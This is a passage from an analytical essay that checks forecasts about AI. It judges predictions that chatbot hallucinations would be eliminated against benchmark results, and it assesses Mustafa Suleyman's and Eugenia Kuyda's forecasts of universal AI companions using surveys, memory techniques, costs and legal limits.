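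The summarising test gives a rough idea of how often models would still make errors after a successful search. The three models already had the right document, as they would after such a search, yet 3.3% to 7% of their summaries contained unsupported claims.

Search can also introduce errors. Voss describes an October 2026 study by the marketing firm First Page Sage, in which the three lowest-ranked platforms got citations wrong more often than answers. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims circulating online, and some repeated misinformation even after the charity had published corrections. None of these figures isolates the effect of search, which would require asking the same model the same questions with and without search.

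### Verdicts on the promises

| Forecast | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, as Marcus recalls it: hallucinations go away in three months | 2023 or early 2024 | Not met |
| Crovitz: models begin to stop making things up | 2024 | Cannot be scored |
| Habib: solved within a year | April 2025 | Not met |
| Suleyman: largely eliminated | 2025 | Not met in the ordinary sense of the words |

Habib's deadline passed in April 2025. In May, according to Axios, the US health department published a report that cited nonexistent studies, and the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that attributed invented books to real authors. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who tracks court decisions involving invented evidence, added more than 30 that month.

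Habib's diagnosis of the problem was more accurate than his forecast of when it would be solved. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated after its initial training and less so after further training. But calibration alone doesn't prevent hallucination. A model whose confidence is spread evenly over 365 dates will still name one of them unless its developers have trained it to say that it doesn't know. The two-answer check is close to what Habib had in mind, because it uses the model's inconsistency as a sign of uncertainty. If "solvable" meant only that a partial remedy would exist, his forecast was already true when he made it, since researchers had published similar checks by 2023.

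Suleyman's forecast was wrong if "largely eliminated" has its usual meaning. At the end of 2025, four of the best models available gave wrong answers to between 28% and 47% of SimpleQA's questions. His next forecast for 2025, in *Agents of action*, was more modest. He expected AI that year to be "way smarter and more accurate", without mentioning elimination or giving a number. That forecast was easy to meet, and it came true.

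### Was the promise met for ordinary questions?

A defender of Suleyman could argue that SimpleQA is an unfair test because few people ask chatbots questions as obscure as when a particular Mexican general was vice president. The defender could add that by 2025 models were wrong far less than 20% of the time on ordinary questions, so the forecast came true by his own definition.

The promise has some support. The best evidence is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. Across all 18 models tested, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, so invented facts were presumably rarer still. These results are from November 2026, but models from 2025 would probably also have stayed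 below 20% on most of the questions.

The 20% version of Suleyman's forecast can't be scored without an agreed set of questions, because the result depends on the test. Models already met the 20% definition on some tests when he announced the forecast, so it predicted nothing about those tests. By June 2023, for example, the best model was getting less than 14% of MMLU's exam questions wrong. On SimpleQA, all four models of late 2025 fail the definition, but all four roughly meet it if they use the two-answer check.

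It is also generous to call the questions on which models do well "ordinary", because many ordinary people ask about money, and the models in Randall's report failed on 57% of financial questions. Even a low error rate matters when many people use a chatbot. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one easy question a week and 2% of the answers were wrong, ChatGPT would give 24 million wrong answers a week.

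### "This isn't fixable"

Other experts doubted that hallucination would ever go away, the Associated Press reported (O'Brien, 2023). Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said in the article that the problem "isn't fixable" and called it "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases".

Kalai and colleagues give a counterexample to the literal claim. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond the initial stage. But nobody would want that program as a chatbot. They also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full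 range of valid ones. Bender's claim was about the uses people propose for chatbots, and most of those require going beyond a fixed list of answers.

The mathematician Atsushi Suzuki of the University of Hong Kong gives a more useful reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. He accepts that some errors will always remain but argues that they can become too rare to matter in practice. A proof that a model must fail on some questions doesn't show how often anyone will ask them. Gemini 4 Carbon's result of at most about 2% wrong on a difficult test supports Suzuki on difficult factual questions. The drawback is that Carbon may have left up to half of the questions without a full answer.

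Like other forecasts of permanent failure, Bender's can't be confirmed, but in more than three years no general chatbot has stopped making things up entirely. Late in 2025 the prediction market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8%, and a follow-up for the end of 2028 has stood at 45%. Neither market has a numerical criterion for "fixed", so the 45% may partly reflect guesses about how strictly its creator will judge the outcome.

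### What a mature chatbot would have to do

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a mistake does, so a chatbot could be mature enough to help with a pub quiz but not to work in a pharmacy. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79 of every hundred questions right and 12 wrong on AA-Omniscience. If each wrong answer loses one point, it scores 67, the best result on the test. Under a nine-point penalty, one of those Kalai and colleagues suggest, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Gemini 4 Carbon's would score at least 24. Fable might have declined to answer more often if the penalty had been stated in the prompt, but a person asking about a drug dose doesn't usually state one.

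A chatbot would also have to adjust how often it guesses when it is told the penalty for a wrong answer. When the four models of late 2025 were told they would lose three or nine points for each wrong answer, they all declined to answer more often. But they still guessed so much that they scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

Chatbots also need to be consistent, because people rely on them repeatedly. Kelly and colleagues arranged their easy questions in families of four similar ones. When a model had to get all four right, the top five models averaged 85.8% and the best reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the shortfall comes from small error rates adding up, as in the Tower of Hanoi, rather than from a separate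 weakness. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time will get four in a row right about 89% of the time, and one that is right 99.5% of the time will do so about 98% of the time.

Courts have started to hold companies responsible for the errors that remain. In May 2026, according to Voss, a Munich court ruled that the AI answers above Google's search results are the company's "own statement", which makes Google directly liable for harmful falsehoods in them. By June a public tracker had counted 1,598 US court cases involving invented citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. Far more lawyers may have been using the models, and more people were looking for the mistakes, so the increase doesn't show that models were getting worse.

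Users may have stopped checking chatbots' answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* warns that people may give up verifying answers once a chatbot is right often enough, and the remaining errors are the convincing ones. If a chatbot is wrong 20% of the time and its user checks nine answers in ten, about 2% of the answers are both wrong and unchecked. If the error rate falls to 5% and the user, reassured, checks only one answer in five, that share doubles to 4%.

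## The forecast of an AI companion for everyone by about 2031

On 15 January 2026, software developer Haider posted a video clip on X in which Mustafa Suleyman, now the head of Microsoft AI, predicted that everybody would have their own AI companion in five years. He said it would "see what you see, hear what you hear", understand its user's preferences and motivations, and feel like "an ever-present aid or friend". Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI Chief says we'll have intimate AI companions within 5 years* quotes the prediction. If Suleyman said this that month, the forecast is due in January 2031. The recording may be older, which would make the deadline earlier.

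The forecast changed as people passed it on. Haider summarised it as a companion that knows what people "see, hear, prefer, and feel", but in the quoted passage Suleyman uses "feel" only for how the companion will seem to its user. The claim that the companion will know people's feelings is therefore Haider's, although it could hardly understand their motivations without some idea of their feelings. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *In 5 Years, Everyone Will Have an AI Companion, Says Mustafa Suleyman* went further, reporting that the companion would see, hear, prefer and feel the same as the user.

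Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of the companion app Replika, made a similar forecast in 2024. According to the media company Valuetainment, she expected most people to have a virtual companion in five to ten years, or between 2029 and 2034. She thought these companions would become as important as the iPhone, and imagined walking to a coffee shop beside a Replika that she could see through her glasses. Her forecast was easier to meet because it covered most people rather than everybody and allowed up to twice as long.

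Both forecasters have sold the kind of product they were predicting. Replika claimed 2 million active users and 500,000 paying subscribers in July 2023, when Kuyda was its chief executive, according to *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI, whose supportive chatbot Pi reached a million daily users before most of the team moved to Microsoft in 2024. Microsoft sells Copilot, an assistant with memory, an animated avatar and a feature called Vision. Suleyman and Kuyda presumably know more than most people about how customers use companions, but they also benefit if investors and customers believe everyone will soon have one.

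### Four claims in one forecast

With Haider's addition, the forecast combines four claims, and each faces a different obstacle.

| Part | Available in late 2026 | Missing | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Assistants that keep information about a user between chats | Dependable recall over years | Technical |
| Continuous sight and hearing | Voice and video chat, smart speakers, glasses with AI | A companion that runs all day | Commercial and legal |
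| Perception of feeling | Recognition of strong emotion, or of feelings put into words | Recognition of mild or hidden emotion | Technical |
| Use by everyone | About half of US adults use a chatbot | The other half, and wider interest in companionship | What people want |

Recognizing feelings has the weakest record of the four, since current voice models still miss mild frustration that strangers can often hear. Speed is a smaller problem because the best voice systems already reply in about a second.

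### How a chatbot remembers

A language model does not normally learn from its conversations, because the numbers that make it up stay the same after training. It starts each new chat with no memory of earlier ones. To give a chatbot a memory, engineers have to add material from earlier conversations to the context, which is the text the software gives the model. There are three common ways to do this.

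The simplest way for a chatbot to remember a user is to store notes. During a chat, the model writes down short facts, such as "vegetarian" or "works at a bakery", and the software adds them to the start of later chats. Notes take up little space, and users can check and correct them if the product allows it. But a note leaves out most of the conversation it came from, and it can go out of date, for example if the user leaves the bakery and nothing prompts the model to replace the note.

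Retrieval keeps more detail. The software saves whole conversations, divides them into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's new message in the same way and adds the passages with the most similar numbers to the context. A common measure treats the two lists as arrows, **a** and **b**, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

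similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. But a passage can be important without being similar to the user's request. If a user asks what to cook for Sam on Friday, the most important passage may be last year's story about an ambulance and a peanut sauce, which doesn't look much like a request for a recipe and may refer to Sam only as "he".

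The third way is to put the entire history into a long context and have the model find the relevant parts. This can work for months of typed chat, but not for long if the companion hears everything. A context of a million tokens (words or parts of words) holds roughly 750,000 English words. A companion that hears 20,000 words a day would fill it in less than six weeks. In five years it would hear more than 36 million words, and it would also need room for what it sees, since the forecast includes vision.

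A product can combine the three methods, but it still has to select what to store and what to retrieve. Remembering a user's birthday is therefore a poor test of memory. In a better test, people would talk to a companion for six months, then ask it about facts they mentioned once in passing, facts that have since changed, and things they never told it. The last group is necessary because models tend to guess, and a companion that invents a friend's diagnosis does more harm than one that forgets it.

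### The cost of listening all day

Chatbots can already use a camera and a microphone during a call, but Suleyman's companion would have to use them for most of the day. At GPT-Live's business price of $3 an hour, 16 hours of use would cost $48 a day, or about $17,500 a year, not counting video or the stronger model that does the reasoning. That cost would have to fall more than 70-fold to fit within a subscription of $20 a month.

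This estimate is probably too high for a real product, because a device could run a small, cheap program most of the time and use the full model only when something happened. Prices may also fall a lot by 2031. So although cost is a good explanation for why nobody sells such a companion to everyone today, it gives little reason to think nobody will in five years.

The law may be harder to change. A companion that hears what its owner hears also hears the owner's friends, colleagues and doctor, who never agreed to it. Some American states require everyone in a private conversation to consent to a recording. In the European Union, employers could not give staff a companion that reads their feelings from their voices.

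Harm to users could bring further restrictions. Windows Central notes that one family is suing OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) describes emotional harms associated with chatbots among adults and minors, generally after they had turned to a chatbot for intimacy or mental health support. The division also concludes that policymakers can't usefully separate "AI companions" from other chatbots. A law meant for companion apps could therefore affect general assistants such as Copilot, which are the most likely way for everyone to get a companion.

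Many potential users also worry about privacy. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center (2026), 71% expected the growing use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Of those who did not use chatbots, 54% said concern about their personal information was a major reason why.

### Who has a companion now

In the largest recent survey of young people, Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and 82% had used it to look something up. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes the 33% both as the share who "had an AI companion" and as the share who had used AI as one. These are different claims, because someone who tried a companion app for an evening may not have an AI companion.

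A second survey got a similar result with the stronger wording. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes research in 11 countries by the Christian youth organisation Young Life. More than a third of the adolescents and young adults surveyed said they had an AI companion, and most of those who did said it was easier to open up to than some of the people close to them.

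Neither figure measures how often people use their companions. In the Gallup study, only about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom used AI for any purpose at least once a day, so daily use for companionship there can't be higher than that. In Brazil, almost 40% used AI daily. Almost half of the Australians who had a companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was medium.

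The figures for American adults depend heavily on the question:

- In July 2025, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 16% had used AI for companionship at some time and 6% did so every day.
- In February 2026, Pew Research Center found that 4% ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% ever used them for emotional support or advice.
- In May 2026, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users".

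Taken at face value, the first two surveys would mean that more people used AI for companionship every day in 2025 than ever used it that way in 2026. Use could have fallen, but the surveys' different wording is a more likely cause. AP-NORC let people decide what companionship meant. Pew listed emotional support separately and asked only about chatbots, which may have left out people who talk to a smart speaker.

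The 27% is high because the center, part of Elon University, counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 20% of this group (about 5% of adult internet users) had used AI when they felt lonely, and about 31% (about 8% of adult internet users) considered their chatbot a friend.

People can also overstate survey findings when they repeat them. CHC, a children's mental health organisation, summarises a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, but only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, evidently describing the same survey, reported that 72% had sought AI companions for more personal conversations.

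### What people want

Half of American adults don't use chatbots. In Pew's February survey, 67% of non-users, or about a third of all adults, thought it unlikely that they would use one in the next year. The most common major reason for not using chatbots was lack of interest, at 60%, while 45% didn't trust them to be accurate and 29% didn't know how to use them.

Kuyda told a Fortune conference in 2023 that relationships with chatbots would lose their stigma, as online dating had since the early 2000s. But only 3% of non-users in Pew's survey gave fear of what others would think as a major reason for not using chatbots. Embarrassment may matter more for romance than for chatbots in general, but removing it would not make the uninterested majority of non-users want one.

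People who already use AI for personal matters aren't all attached to it either. In the Elon University survey, 59% of them generally preferred talking to friends and family, 11% preferred AI, and 27% valued both about equally. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they wouldn't miss it at all.

Young people use chatbots for support more than older people do. One in five American adults under 30 gets emotional support from a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. But in a separate Pew survey in June 2026, about half of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who use them for loneliness. Among all adults, 39% thought chatbots did more to hurt such people and 19% thought they did more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of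 AI chatbots for mental health support*.

A survey of nearly 10,000 people in six large economies had more hopeful results. Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026) reports that almost half of young adults thought AI romantic companionship would make people happier over the next decade by providing emotional support, compared with a quarter of people aged 55 and over. The surveys covered different countries and different kinds of companionship, and a person could believe both that today's chatbots harm lonely people and that later ones will help.

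### The expert panel's 15%

In 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made a forecast that comes due within weeks of Suleyman's. Murphy and colleagues asked the panel what proportion of US adults would "self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily" by 1 January of 2028, 2031 and 2041. The panel had AP-NORC's figure of 6% as a starting point.

| Date | Median expert | Middle half of experts |
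|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 10% | 8–15% |
| 1 January 2031 | 15% | 10.9–25% |
| 1 January 2041 | 30% | 16–40% |

The typical expert saw a one-in-four chance that the figure for 2031 would be above 25%. For 2041, three-quarters of the experts gave a median forecast of 40% or less, though a tenth expected more than 60%. The public's median forecast for 2041 was 20%.

Experts with high forecasts cited loneliness, teenagers who would carry their habits into adulthood, and AI in devices that people already own. One had "Grok in my car, Alexa in my kitchen, and Meta in my glasses" in 2025 and missed them when they weren't available, but did not use them for companionship. Another compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily in 2021. Facebook was 17 years old by then, so the comparison supports a large market, but not one that includes everyone within five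 years.

Experts who gave low forecasts doubted that software could replace human contact, or expected stigma and regulation to hold back adoption. One estimated the size of the market from the share of American adults in therapy, about a quarter. That estimate may be too low, because a chatbot costs less than a therapist and people may want company without wanting treatment.

Growth in daily use from 6% in July 2025 to 15% at the start of 2031 is about 18% a year. Reaching 100% by then would require about 67% a year. ChatGPT has grown faster than that, but from a small base, and growth gets harder once the people who most want a product already have it. The panel has been too cautious about what AI models can do, so companions may improve sooner than its members expect. Better companions would still need to attract people who currently have no interest in a chatbot.

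People could dispute the result of the panel's question. Any credible, nationally representative poll from the preceding 12 months can settle it, and the rules count emotional support, social interaction and simulated relationships as well as companionship. A poll that covered all four would probably find more users than one that covered only companionship. Given the gap between AP-NORC and Pew, the choice of poll could affect the result more than two years of real growth.

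The question is also narrower than Suleyman's forecast in one respect. He predicted an "aid or friend", so a person who relies on an AI all day to manage appointments should count in his favour, even if they would never call it a companion. By that standard, the present figure is closer to the 24% of American adults who use a chatbot every day. That is still an overestimate, because many of them use it only to search for information or to do their jobs.

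### Different readings, different verdicts

| Reading of the forecast | Nearest present figure | Likely verdict in January 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Most young people have used AI as a companion at least once | 33% in 16 countries | Could well be met |
| Most adults use a chatbot daily | 24% in the US | Could be met |
| Most adults use AI for companionship daily | 6% in the US in 2025 | Very unlikely to be met |
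| Everyone has a companion that remembers, sees and hears all day | Close to zero | Almost certainly not met |

Neither the first reading nor the last is a fair interpretation of what Suleyman said. A spokesperson could use the first to announce that the prediction had come true, and a critic could refute the last by finding one person without a companion.

Without an agreed measure, forecasts may be impossible to score. This happened with an older Metaculus question, in which MaxR (2021) apparently asked how many people would have a romantic AI companion before 2025. The combined forecast was 5.84 million, but the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous" in February 2025.

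A fair criterion for Suleyman's forecast would count it as met if, on 15 January 2031, at least 80% of US adults use a personal AI every day that passes two tests:

- **Memory:** it correctly answers at least 90% of questions about what its user told it six months or more earlier, including facts that have changed, and admits when it was never told.
- **Sight and hearing:** it takes in sound and pictures for at least eight hours on an ordinary day, without the user having to start each session.

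Independent testers would list the products that pass, and a nationally representative poll from the previous 12 months would then measure how many people use at least one of those products every day. The 80% threshold allows for people who refuse any new technology. Limiting the poll to the United States also makes the forecast easier to meet, since a companion will be harder to afford in poorer countries. The criterion doesn't require anyone to call the AI a friend. The AI's ability to perceive feelings should be judged separately because Suleyman didn't clearly promise it, and the comparison with a close relative's guesses would be the test. The same poll could test Kuyda's forecast, with a threshold of 50% and a deadline at the end of 2034, but without the eight-hour rule, which she never implied.

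The forecast can be partly checked before 2031. For it to come true, daily chatbot use would have to rise from 24% to at least 80%, or about 11 percentage points a year. That pace is conceivable, since the share of American adults who used chatbots at all rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though Pew changed the wording of its question in between. If daily use of any chatbot is still well below 45% in early 2028, the forecast will be far behind schedule. It would also count against the forecast if most buyers of glasses that could see and hear all day switched those functions off.
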